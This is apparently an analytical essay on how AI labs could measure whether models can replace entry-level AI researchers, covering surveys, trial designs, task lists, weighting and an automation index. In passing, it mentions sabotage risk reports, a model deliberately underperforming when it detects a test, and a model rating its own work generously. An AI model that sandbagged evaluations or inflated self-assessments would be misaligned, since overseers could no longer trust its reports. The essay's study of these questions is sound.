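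The question about a drop-in replacement also did not cover labs that reorganise around AI agents. A participant could correctly answer that Opus 4.6 would fail in a junior's role and still believe that her team no longer needed a junior. She would have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic would have counted her answer as evidence that the model had not met the threshold.

It was also unclear which researcher the model had to replace. Participants judged whether it could replace an L4 in their own field, and Anthropic expected a model at the threshold to get many positive answers across most or all fields. But the policy referred to "an entry-level, remote-only Researcher". If a model could replace the juniors on only one team, it would have met a literal reading of the policy long before most participants answered yes.

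In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi responded to the Mythos Preview results by questioning where the burden of proof lay. A reader took him to mean that the results should have to rule out the model being a drop-in replacement, and that they didn't. Anthropic's 2025 policy set much the same burden of proof, and a survey in which most people answer "probably not" doesn't meet it.

### Sabotage reports without a verdict

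Anthropic had anticipated the ambiguity. When it released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. These reports assess whether a model might work against its developer or users and what safeguards would prevent it. Each report would meet the standard the policy set for the affirmative case at the entry-level threshold, so the company would comply with its policy without having to make hard decisions about borderline models.

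In 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on its deployed models, together with an internal review and an independent review by METR. Anthropic concluded in the report that the risk that misaligned actions by the models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible.

Opus 4.6 was the first test of the promise. Anthropic had placed the model below the threshold but in a "gray zone" where the margin was unclear. It published the sabotage report on 10 February 2026 with some passages redacted, and METR saw a version that included five of them. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks. Prior public use also raised its confidence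 in the later survey review.

The promise replaced the question of whether a model could do a junior researcher's job with the easier question of whether it was better than Opus 4.5. That is usually obvious, and answering it doesn't require defining a junior researcher. Opus 4.6 already had the ASL-3 security that the threshold required, so once the report was written, finding that the model could do the job would have added little to Anthropic's obligations.

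This was a good solution for a safeguard that consists of writing a report. A report mainly takes staff time, so a company can write one too early without losing much. The solution would be much harder to apply to a safeguard that slows research or keeps a model out of use, because a company would have a strong reason to wait for proof.

### What a better test would cost

The survey could be improved with no more than a few days' work, though it would still only collect opinions. METR recommends letting staff give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "<1% chance". It also recommends a larger sample, neutral wording, and a description of how much access each participant had to the model. Anthropic could also show participants the same short description of the job and contact people who gave each kind of answer.

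A more direct test would give the model the job for a trial period. A company could fill twenty junior posts for three months, ten with new employees and ten with copies of the model. Each would have a manager, real projects and the same computing budget, and the managers would record every hour of help they gave. At the end, researchers from other teams would read the code, results and messages from each post, with names and times removed, and decide whether they would keep whoever did the work. They would also guess which posts the model held, so that the company could check whether they had judged the work or the writing style.

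The company would have to set the standard for success before the trial. It might count a post as a success only if the assessors would keep the worker and the manager gave no more help than the human juniors needed. If the model succeeded in at most one of its ten posts, the company could be fairly confident that the model was not yet doing the job, because a model with an even chance of success in each post would do that badly only about 1% of the time. If the model succeeded in five, the company could not rule out that it had reached the threshold.

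The cost is manageable, at under $2 million before the computing for the experiments themselves. Ten people for three months would cost $1 million at $400,000 a year, which Anthropic has used as an example of a researcher's cost, and they would produce useful work. Running an agent continuously for three months would cost about $48,000, or $480,000 for ten, at the $22 an hour that computing cost in Anthropic's earlier trial of research agents. Three assessors spending two days on each of the twenty posts would add roughly $200,000 at the same salary as the researchers.

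Time is a bigger problem. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, so a three-month trial of the first would have ended after the second was public. A company could save time by starting with one week of the ambiguous work that staff said Opus 4.6 handled badly. It would stop there if the model failed most of those assignments. Otherwise, it would run the full trial and could treat the threshold as reached until the results came in.

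The trial would also create some of the danger it was meant to detect, because a model of uncertain ability would have a junior researcher's access to code, experiments and colleagues for three months. The model might also deliberately do poor work if it detected that it was being tested, which Anthropic already tests for separately. Anthropic would therefore need to have its monitoring and sabotage report ready before the trial began, so it could not use the trial to decide whether to prepare them.

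## Breaking AI research into tasks

A trial period would test the whole job at once, but a task-share definition and the every-task reading of the whole-role definition both need a list of the job's tasks for the assessor to check. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have divided AI research in several ways. They largely agree on the main stages of the work, but not on how finely to divide them.

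### Published lists

In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, each for an hour, about their daily work and what AI might take over. He sorted the work into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. He divided some of these further, so that designing experiments, for example, included writing a first working version, making existing code more efficient, and debugging.

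Researchers don't go through these stages in order. A bug or a strange result starts a smaller cycle inside the larger one, with its own hypothesis and experiment. Six of the eight researchers stressed how much a project depends on planning, though their descriptions suggested that planning took little time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming.

The list also depended on whom Owen interviewed. Only two participants described running experiments as a distinct set of tasks, but for both it was a large part of the work, and one painstakingly kept a spreadsheet of training jobs. Participants who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them. A different group of eight researchers might have produced a list in which running experiments was the biggest item, or one that left it out.

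Owen's list has remained more accurate than most of his participants' forecasts. Only two participants expected AI agents to carry out experiments from a researcher's plain-language description within five years. Less than two years later, Anthropic reported that Claude could match or beat skilled people at well-specified experiments.

Anthropic divides the work more simply into engineering, which means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, and research, which means choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding which ideas to try next. It also describes how tasks change with experience. A new employee might fix a broken export button, a more experienced one might find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Seniority here depends on how much of the problem someone else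 has already defined, which varies within both engineering and research.

Epoch AI published the most detailed list of AI research tasks in June 2026. Economists who study automation usually rely on O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks. The job in it closest to frontier AI researcher has only fifteen tasks. One of them, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI replaced the fifteen with more than sixty, drawn from published research and brainstorming, and rated each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it from start to finish with little or no human involvement). Anthropic has since used this scale to measure its own research, labelling the levels AL0 to AL5.

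OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies the same list to the work its researchers give to coding agents, and names the six phases Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The phases resemble Owen's areas, but their tasks are much more specific. For instance, one group of tasks under Run consists of watching a training run, catching problems as they appear and getting the run back to normal.

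### An invented week

This table shows how a junior researcher might spend a hypothetical 40-hour week before she hands any of her work to AI. It also shows where each task might fit among the six phases.

| Task | Hours | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 4 | Analyze |
| Proposing experiments | 2 | Design |
| Writing experiment code | 10 | Build |
| Running jobs | 5 | Run |
| Debugging | 6 | Build |
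| Analysing results | 5 | Analyze |
| Deciding what to try next | 2 | Decide |
| Writing up | 3 | Communicate |
| Meetings and reviewing colleagues' code | 2 | Communicate |
| Getting approval and answering for results | 1 | Communicate |
| **Total** | **40** | |

The hours follow the pattern in Owen's interviews. Coding and debugging take sixteen hours, while proposing experiments and deciding what to try next take four hours in total.

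Some tasks don't fit neatly into one phase. Debugging belongs under Build if the fault is in the code, but under Run if a job crashes overnight. Answering for results doesn't really fit in any of the phases.

Anthropic's two categories leave more of the week unassigned. Writing code, running jobs and debugging are engineering, and take 21 hours. Proposing experiments, analysing results and deciding what to try next are research, and take nine. The other ten hours are spent on reading, writing up, meetings, code review and approvals, none of which appear in the company's short description of the categories. If AI took over all the engineering, it would be doing 52.5% of her week, or 70% if the assessor left those ten hours out of the total.

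### Splitting one task into two

Suppose the researcher meets ten bugs during her six hours of debugging. Nine are routine. The program stops and prints an error message, and she fixes each one in twenty minutes. The tenth produces wrong results without an error message and takes her three hours. A model can fix the nine routine bugs but not the tenth.

An assessor who sees the model fix nine bugs out of ten will probably mark debugging as automated if it is listed as a single task. If routine and baffling bugs are listed as separate tasks, only the routine ones count as automated, and they take up only half the debugging hours.

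How the assessor divides the work into tasks can decide whether the model meets a threshold. Suppose the model can also do the reading, write the code, run the jobs, analyse the results and write them up. If debugging counts as one task, the assessor credits the model with 33 of the 40 hours, or 82.5%, which satisfies an 80% task-share definition. If debugging is split in two, the same model is credited with only 30 hours of the same week, or 75%, and falls short.

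Splitting tasks can also raise the total. She might spend one of her two hours of deciding what to try next on small choices that the model makes well, such as which setting to change in the next run. One of the two hours of meetings and code review might be review that the model can do. If the assessor splits those tasks too, the model can do two more hours of the work, which brings its total to exactly 80%. Each split is reasonable, so an assessor who wants a particular answer can probably find a defensible list of tasks that produces it.

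Under the whole-role definition, splitting a task can't turn a failure into a pass, because the model has to fix both kinds of bug whether they are listed as one task or two. However, an assessor using a coarse list can still miss the failure.

Researchers draw the boundaries between tasks in different places. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a shorter account of the same interviews, reports one participant's estimate that debugging took about 70% of coding time if it included everything after the code first failed to work. By that standard, debugging would take about eleven of the sixteen coding hours in the invented week, not six. Another participant said that bugs with no error message were much harder to fix, and that AI able to fix them would be "infinitely more useful".

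They also disagreed about how much time automating a precisely described task would save. Owen asked them to imagine an AI that could replace one standard component of a model with a version that uses less compute, then retrain the model and test it. One participant thought such an AI would automate 60% of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

Broad categories persist partly because they make large datasets manageable. Anthropic (2026), in a report on the economic effects of AI, sorted Claude conversations by O*NET task. The most common task in November 2025 was "modifying software to correct errors", which accounted for 6% of conversations on its website and 10% of records from business customers. That category covers both missing brackets and incidents like one Anthropic later described among its own engineers, in which a routine upgrade began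 crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure setting in about two hours, which the company says would normally have taken two to three days. As models improve, more bugs become routine, so a list that separates routine bugs from baffling ones may need revising a year later.

Epoch AI splits a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It divided tasks that need "taste" even more finely, because people disagree about when AI will acquire it. This rule is good because it leaves fewer tasks that a model can only half do. But it also makes the list depend on a forecast, so two people with different forecasts will divide the same job differently. A company that plans to use such a list for a threshold should at least settle the divisions before it sees how the new model performs.

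The choice of job matters as much as how it is divided into tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* tests agents on real tasks from its author's own work. This is more realistic than most benchmarks, but someone in a different role at the same organisation might choose different tasks and get a different answer.

### Work that isn't on the list

Some of a junior researcher's work is hard to put on any list because it consists of noticing that a task is needed. Suppose her small model scores 94% on a test where similar models score about 70%. She gets suspicious, checks whether the test questions were in the training data, and finds that they were. A coding agent could have done this twenty-minute check on request, but nobody had asked for it. A list of her tasks written beforehand wouldn't include the check, and one written afterwards would include it as an easy task that AI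 can do.

Under OpenAI's own milestone, people still do this kind of noticing. In September 2026 the company said it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A junior researcher, by contrast, has to define some of her own tasks by the end of her first year.

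Anthropic accounts for some of this work in the automation scale. At AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system would identify a problem, determine what work it requires, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. At AL4, one level down, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. A model could therefore do every listed task well when asked and still not reach the top of the scale.

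Researchers also carry information from one task to the next. For example, a researcher whose job keeps running out of memory might halve the number of examples her model processes at a time. If the new method looks slightly worse than the old one two days later, she remembers that the two runs also differed in this setting. If one agent had fixed the memory problem and another had analysed the results, the second would have known about the change only if the first had recorded it and the second had read the record. Otherwise, the lab could have wrongly attributed the worse result to the method, even though both agents had done their own tasks correctly.

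One of Owen's participants raised a similar problem. If an agent tries a new model design and reports that it failed, the researcher has to decide whether the design is bad or the agent made a mistake. Another participant argued that researchers doing something new need to write the code themselves, so that when something goes wrong, they know about the decisions hidden in the code.

This weakness may be temporary. An agent that runs the whole experiment can record every command, which is more than the researcher can remember. But it also has to recognise which old detail matters now, and in early 2026 Anthropic's staff still reported that Claude Opus 4.6 lost track of context in large codebases.

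A third kind of unlisted work relies on tacit knowledge, which people use but haven't written down. One of Owen's participants said much of their work was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which would never appear in a typical research paper. Another had to work out how a chip was designed to write faster code for it. Both thought AI would struggle with such work because its training data might not cover it.

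OpenAI's experience suggests that some of this knowledge is easier for AI to pick up than feared. Several of its teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI's staff say coding agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's internal systems. Presumably much of what researchers used to ask colleagues is in the code, logs and documentation, where the agents can find it.

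Knowledge of what colleagues are doing may be harder to replace. An Anthropic employee said that asking people for small favours, such as help with a script, used to create "a little debt, a little mutual awareness", which asking Claude doesn't. A researcher who has fixed scripts for six colleagues knows something about six other projects, and might notice that a colleague has already tried her idea. Learning what everyone is working on would be an odd item on a list of tasks, but a lab would be worse off without it.

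A model could therefore pass ten separate tests, one for each task in the invented week, and still fail to do the week's work.

### How using AI changes the list

Any list also goes out of date as people start using AI for the tasks on it. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People have to tell those agents what to do and step in when they go wrong. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. Owen's 2024 list has no category for supervising agents.

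Some of the new work in building AI models is monitoring agents. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review and passed about fifty of the highest-priority cases to people to read.

Other tasks disappear. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise key results, which AI systems might not need if they have other ways of sharing information. It would then no longer matter if a model failed at this task.

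AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that together reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, and the company probably would not have assigned anyone to it for that long. Counting such work makes AI's share of the total look larger. If AI does 30 hours of the invented week and another 40 hours cleaning up old code that nobody would otherwise have touched, it has done 70 hours out of 80, or 87.5%. But its share of the researcher's original job is still 75%. Anthropic avoided this problem in a March 2026 staff poll by asking about productivity only on the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway.

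A new list of the researcher's tasks, drawn up after automation, would make AI's share of the work look too small, because she now spends the 30 hours AI freed up on harder problems and supervising agents. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

Automating some of a job's tasks can leave quite a different job with the same title. In its economic report, Anthropic considered how various occupations would change without the tasks it had observed Claude doing. Travel agents would lose complicated planning and be left with buying tickets and collecting payments. Property managers would lose bookkeeping and spend more of their time negotiating contracts.

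### Fixing the list at a past date

Fixing the list at a past date would keep the threshold from moving as the job changes and would let a company compare one model with the next.

The main objection to a fixed list is that it describes how people used to do research. Epoch AI warns that AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, and that a list based on human work "would completely miss the action". A company could then be making dangerously fast progress with half the old tasks undone. This is a good reason to use other measures alongside a task list, and Anthropic's current threshold also includes a test of pace. But it doesn't justify changing the list over time, because a list of what people do now would miss the same progress.

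A fixed list would still need rules for the changes that AI brings. If a task has disappeared, the company could count it as automated, provided that the lab still gets the result the task was for and nobody does it in another form. If people have new work only because AI has taken over an old task, the hours they spend on it should be subtracted from the hours AI saved. For example, if AI writes code that used to take a researcher ten hours but she spends three hours checking it, AI has automated seven hours of work. Extra work beyond the old tasks that nobody would have done without AI should be left out.

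Choosing the date for the baseline is harder. Owen's list dates from before the companies relied on coding agents, but it comes from eight interviews and has no reliable figures for how long researchers spend on each task, which he named as a natural next step to measure. Epoch AI's list is far more detailed, but by the time it appeared, Claude was already writing most of the code that Anthropic merged, so the job had changed. A company that wanted a baseline from before that change would have to reconstruct it from old calendars, code histories and messages. That seems feasible, since Anthropic already uses Slack messages and other work records to measure automation. But those records would show what a junior researcher wrote in 2024 much more clearly than how long she spent deciding to write it.

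## Measuring the share of research work that AI does

To calculate the percentage of work that AI does, a company with a fixed list of tasks must also decide how much weight to give each task and how much human help a task can involve and still count as automated.

The task share is the total weight of the automated tasks divided by the total weight of all the tasks:

S = Σ wᵢaᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of a task, and aᵢ is 1 if AI has automated the task and 0 if it hasn't. Under an 80% task-share definition, a model meets the threshold when S reaches 0.8.

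### What each weight favours

The simplest method weights every task equally. Suppose a model can do six of the ten tasks in the invented 40-hour week: reading, writing code, running jobs, debugging, analysing results and writing up. Its share is then 60%. If tasks are weighted by the hours a person would need without AI, its share is 82.5%, because those six tasks take 33 of the 40 hours. The model therefore meets an 80% threshold only when tasks are weighted by hours. It doesn't meet the whole-role definition under either method, because someone still has to propose experiments, decide what to try next, take part in meetings and reviews, and answer for the results.

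Counting tasks gives more weight to the parts of the job that the list divides more finely. If an assessor split the reading into research papers and colleagues' documents, and the model could do both, the model would have automated seven of eleven tasks, or 64%. Its share of the hours would still be 82.5%.

Weighting tasks by hours counts long tasks more heavily. Under an 80% definition, a model must be able to do a particular task only if that task takes more than 20% of the hours. In the invented week, writing code is the only such task, at 25%. Deciding what to try next takes 5%, so a model could be hopeless at it and still meet the definition.

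Weighting tasks by wages gives the same share as weighting them by hours if the list covers one person's job, because she earns the same salary whatever she is doing. The share changes if the company prices each task at what it would pay a specialist. If a specialist costs $100 an hour for the six tasks the model can do and $300 an hour for the other four, the model's share is $3,300 out of $5,400, or 61%. Wage weights count scarce skills more heavily. If AI gets good at programming and this makes human programmers cheaper to hire, programming gets less weight, and AI's measured share can fall.

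The value of the output is closest to what a lab cares about, but it is very hard to divide among tasks because a useful result requires both the code and a sensible experiment. If the lab weighted each task by how much value would be lost without it, several tasks would each account for nearly all the value of a week's work, and the weights would add up to far more than the week was worth. Senior staff could instead divide 100 points among the tasks. If they gave 50 points to proposing experiments and deciding what to try next, a model that could do neither would score at most 50%, so meeting the 80% definition would require it to do at least some of that work.

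| Weight | Share for the same model | What the weight favours |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 60% | Work that the list divides finely |
| Human hours | 82.5% | Long tasks, especially coding |
| Specialist wages, as above | 61% | Scarce skills |
| Value, with half the points for choosing experiments | At most 50% | Whatever senior staff think matters most |

Hours are probably the best of these measures for a threshold, mainly because a company can record them and an outsider can check the records. The other three depend more on opinion or market prices.

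A company can also give partial credit for tasks that AI completes only some of the time, which makes aᵢ in the formula a fraction. In its January 2026 report on the economic effects of AI, Anthropic estimated the share of each occupation that Claude could perform by weighting tasks by their importance and by how often Claude succeeded at them. If the model in the invented week succeeded 90% of the time at each of its six tasks, its share by hours would drop from 82.5% to about 74%.

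Even that may be too high, because someone still has to find the tenth that is wrong. Anthropic also found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that take humans longer. A company would therefore need to directly measure success on long tasks, which count most when tasks are weighted by hours.

### How much help is allowed

Most research tasks at an AI company now involve both a person and a model, so somebody has to decide when aᵢ changes from 0 to 1. Epoch AI published a scale with its task list that grades each task by how much the AI does and how much direction it still needs. The last column below applies the scale to a training run that has crashed.

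| Level | Epoch AI's description, in brief | A crashed training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing | The researcher finds and fixes the fault alone |
| AL1, marginal | AI is handy for looking things up or polishing text, but doesn't change how people work | She asks AI what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI suggests causes, and she tests them and writes the fix |
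| AL3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | AI searches the logs, she picks the likeliest cause, and AI writes the fix |
| AL4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks AI to get the run going again and approves what it did |
| AL5, autonomous | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement | AI notices the crash, fixes it and restarts the run |

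The choice of level can affect the share even more than the choice of weights. Suppose the model in the invented week reaches AL4 at writing code and running jobs, which take 15 hours, and AL3 at the other four tasks it can do, which take 18. Its share by hours is 82.5% if AL3 counts as automated, 37.5% if only AL4 does, and zero at AL5. If an 80% threshold doesn't name a level, we can't tell whether the model has met it.

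Averaging the levels hides too much, although it would avoid the need to choose one. A job with half its work at AL1 and half at AL5 has the same average, 3, as a job done entirely at AL3. In the first job a person still does half the work almost alone, whereas in the second AI does large parts of all the work but can't be left to do any of it on its own.

AL3 seems too low for a threshold about replacing a researcher, because a person still makes the decisions. AL5 may be too high for an entry-level job. A junior researcher takes a broad request from her manager and does most of the work, then her manager corrects and approves it, which is roughly how Epoch AI describes AL4. AL5 would require more independence from the model than the company gives its new employees.

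An AI that reached AL4 on every task would still not be doing the whole job if someone had to give it ten separate requests where a junior researcher would have needed one.

Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and hopes others will find better ways to make them. Two careful raters could easily disagree over words such as "most" and "large chunks", particularly when choosing between AL3 and AL4, where the difference is often how closely someone monitored the work.

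### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has applied the scale to its own research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) presents the result as one of three measurements for the public. The other two are how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes Anthropic's method. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 pieces of model-development work. It organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of which were tasks at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out those tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned each task an automation level.

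Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of Anthropic's AI R&D was rated AL3 or above on the index for August 2026, and 26% was rated AL4 or above, up from less than 1% in February. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area the company measured.

Anthropic comfortably meets an 80% task-share definition if AL3 counts as automated, but it is less than a third of the way there if only AL4 counts. The gap is large because more than 64% of the work was at exactly AL3, where Claude does large parts of a task but a person still directs it closely.

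The 26% also depends on how much each task counted, but Raj and Mint both report it as a share of "work" without explaining the weights. If every task had equal weight, 26% would be about 98 of the 378 detailed tasks. If each task counted in proportion to how often it appeared in the sample, a few very common tasks could make up most of the 26%. Neither weighting would measure hours, since checking a log and planning a month of training runs could each appear as one item.

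The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is large under any weighting, but part of it may come from the cut-off. A task adds nothing to the AL4 figure while a person directs it closely, and its full weight once the person only supervises. If much of the work was just below AL4 in February, a moderate improvement in the models could have moved a lot of it past the cut-off at once.

The July sample also affects the comparison. If Anthropic used the same list for February, the February figure measures how far AI had by then automated the job as it existed in July.

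Mint reports that Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly, but it appears not to have published a newer index figure by early November. METR found that staff used AI mainly as an assistant, which gives some support to the zero at AL5. However, METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as The Indian Express reports.

### Why the share of code is a poor substitute

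AI companies often cite a simpler number, the share of their code that AI writes. At Anthropic, AI wrote more than 80% of merged code (code accepted into the shared codebase) in May 2026, and Google's reported figure is 75% of new code. Press accounts differ on Anthropic's number. The Next Web's headline is *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's is *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

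Writing code takes only ten hours of the example 40-hour week. If every line took equally long to write, a model that wrote 80% of the code would save about eight hours, or 20% of the week. A model that wrote all of the code would save 25%.

AI's share of the code can also rise even if engineers hand over none of their own work. Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code as they once did. If an engineer still wrote as much by hand as before and Claude wrote the rest, Claude's share would be 87.5%. Few engineers probably still write that much by hand, but the code share alone can't show whether they do. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that engineers were making about five times as many code commits (saved sets of changes) as six months earlier, though the study's researchers note that more code isn't necessarily better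 code.

The number also leaves out who made the decisions. A researcher might specify every function, reject the model's first two attempts and accept the third. Another might ask for a working experiment and approve the result an hour later. AI wrote all the code in both cases, but the first task is AL3 at best and the second is AL4. This probably explains much of why Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May but led only 26% of its research work in August.

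METR had access to the company's counts of code and code changes, according to thezvi, but the public version of its study focuses on benchmark scores. That was sensible, since more code may not make the next model better.

Agent hours are no better as a measure. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents working interactively with Anthropic employees were logging six hours for every employee hour. That is 86% of the total hours, but an agent might spend an hour on something that would take a person five minutes, or finish a person's full day of work in ten minutes.

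Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from the same study that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If the six hours included that waiting, the agents were active for about 1.2 hours per employee hour.

Work waits because people can't keep up with what their agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read it all. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems, which they call "meta-work", grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. A measure based on agent output would count everything the agents produced but leave out the time people spent managing them.

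How often people use AI is also a poor guide to how much of the work it does. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. If Claude had done that 60% without help, the staff could have finished the same work in 40% of the time, a productivity gain of 150%. A 50% gain means finishing it in two-thirds of the time, so by their own estimates, Claude saved them only a third of their hours.

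### Objections to the index

The most obvious objection to Anthropic's index is that Claude rated its own work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company concedes that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements. Claude might rate itself generously, or credit an agent with decisions that a person made in an unrecorded conversation. A separate evaluator guards against one agent's mistakes, but not against a blind spot that every copy of Claude shares.

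The company's surveys about replacing a junior researcher showed that human ratings also have serious problems, so using a staff poll instead of Claude could easily make the index worse.

A steady bias would also distort the trend less than the level. If Claude had overstated AI's role equally in February and August, a large measured rise would still reflect a large real one. This requires the standard to stay the same, so Anthropic should have one version of Claude rate both months whenever it updates the index. Otherwise, the result might change just because a newer evaluator interprets "leads" differently.

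Outside checking would help more. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor the index. They could rate the tasks themselves without seeing Claude's answers. Rating all 378 at fifteen minutes each would take one person about 95 hours, which is little time for such an important number. Evaluators could still disagree about how to interpret the evidence. In its November study, METR noted that much of the redacted evidence it had seen at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

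Another objection is that the records can miss human work. An agent logs nearly everything it does, but a researcher who drops a bad idea on her way to lunch leaves no record of it. If the records left out the four hours she spends proposing experiments and deciding what to try next, the invented week would shrink from 40 hours to 36, and the model's share would rise from 82.5% to 92%.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. People often use Slack when something has gone wrong, so a sample of messages may contain too many tasks that needed human help and too few that an agent finished without help. Using several kinds of records, as Anthropic did, reduces both problems somewhat. Asking a few researchers to keep a diary for a week would show which bias is larger.

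Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of predictions of runaway AI progress, raised a deeper objection in a note on the index in September 2026. He argues that delegating tasks isn't the same as automating them, and that automating every task wouldn't automate the whole process. He expects people to hand over anything they understand well enough to specify, and to keep the "interstitial tasks", which are essential but hard to formalise. If so, a list of tasks would leave out the work that people still do. He points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

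Narayanan's objection is strong if AL5 means full autonomy on single tasks, as he reads it. But by Mint's account, an AL5 system would also find its own problems to solve, which is some of the work between tasks. Anthropic could help test Narayanan's claim by publishing separate ratings for the 378 detailed tasks and the 164 broader categories in its hierarchy. If Claude led most of the tasks in a category but people still had to direct the category as a whole, the gap would be a rough measure of the work between tasks.

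The index also measures what Anthropic uses Claude for rather than what Claude can do. It understates Claude's ability if company rules still require a person to approve each step after Claude no longer needs supervision. It overstates Claude's ability if staff let Claude lead a task because nobody has time to supervise it, and the results are worse than before.

Tests of ability avoid this problem but cover only some of the tasks. For example, Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, in which a model gets the code and data from a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. That is good evidence about one task, but a company would need similar evidence for dozens of others, including choosing what to study, before it could calculate a task share from ability alone.

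Until then, usage records are the only source that covers most of the job, and they depend on company policy as well as on what the models can do. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if the leading laboratories agree to slow down. If such an agreement required closer human direction of AI research, the share at AL4 could fall from 26% to 10% in a month without any change in the models' abilities.

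## Uneven abilities and why most tasks may not add up to a role

A model can do most of a researcher's tasks well and still rarely finish a project, because the tasks depend on one another. If the code is wrong, the analysis of its output will be wrong too, and a badly chosen experiment won't produce a useful result even if the code and analysis are good.

### How task results combine

Suppose a project has ten tasks. A model does nine of them correctly 99% of the time, but does the tenth, choosing a sensible experiment, correctly only 30% of the time. Its average success rate across the tasks is 92%. If the project succeeds only when all ten tasks do, and the failures are independent, the chance of success is the product of the ten rates, or about 27%. Perfect performance on the other nine tasks would raise it only to 30%.

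Small failure rates matter too, even if the AI is not especially weak at any task. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, all ten will succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). At 99% each, all ten will succeed about 90% of the time.

These figures assume that failures are independent and that nobody corrects them. But one misunderstanding of the project might spoil six steps at once, which would concentrate the failures in fewer projects. If the model's failures always occurred together, a project with ten steps, each with a 95% success rate, would succeed 95% of the time.

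A job also tolerates more errors than a strict chain does. A typo in a plot label doesn't ruin a project, and a researcher who makes a mistake often finds out within a couple of days. She probably gets fewer than 99 steps in 100 right the first time, but she finishes projects because she notices and fixes most of her mistakes.

The table shows how much this helps a model in a ten-step project, assuming that the model retries a step once if it notices a failure and that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

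| Success per step | No checking | Check catches half of failures | Check catches every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 57% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 99.9% |

Even a weak ability can be enough if each attempt takes few resources and a perfect check identifies any success. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But if it misunderstands the task in the same way each time, every attempt will fail for the same reason.

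Some research tasks are much easier to check than others. A researcher who tries to fix a crash can rerun the program to see whether the fix worked. But when she chooses an experiment, she may not learn for weeks whether it was worth running, and she never sees what the experiments she didn't choose would have shown.

### Agents that did the engineering but not the research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents whole research projects to do alone. The agents worked on the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model has changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits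 for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

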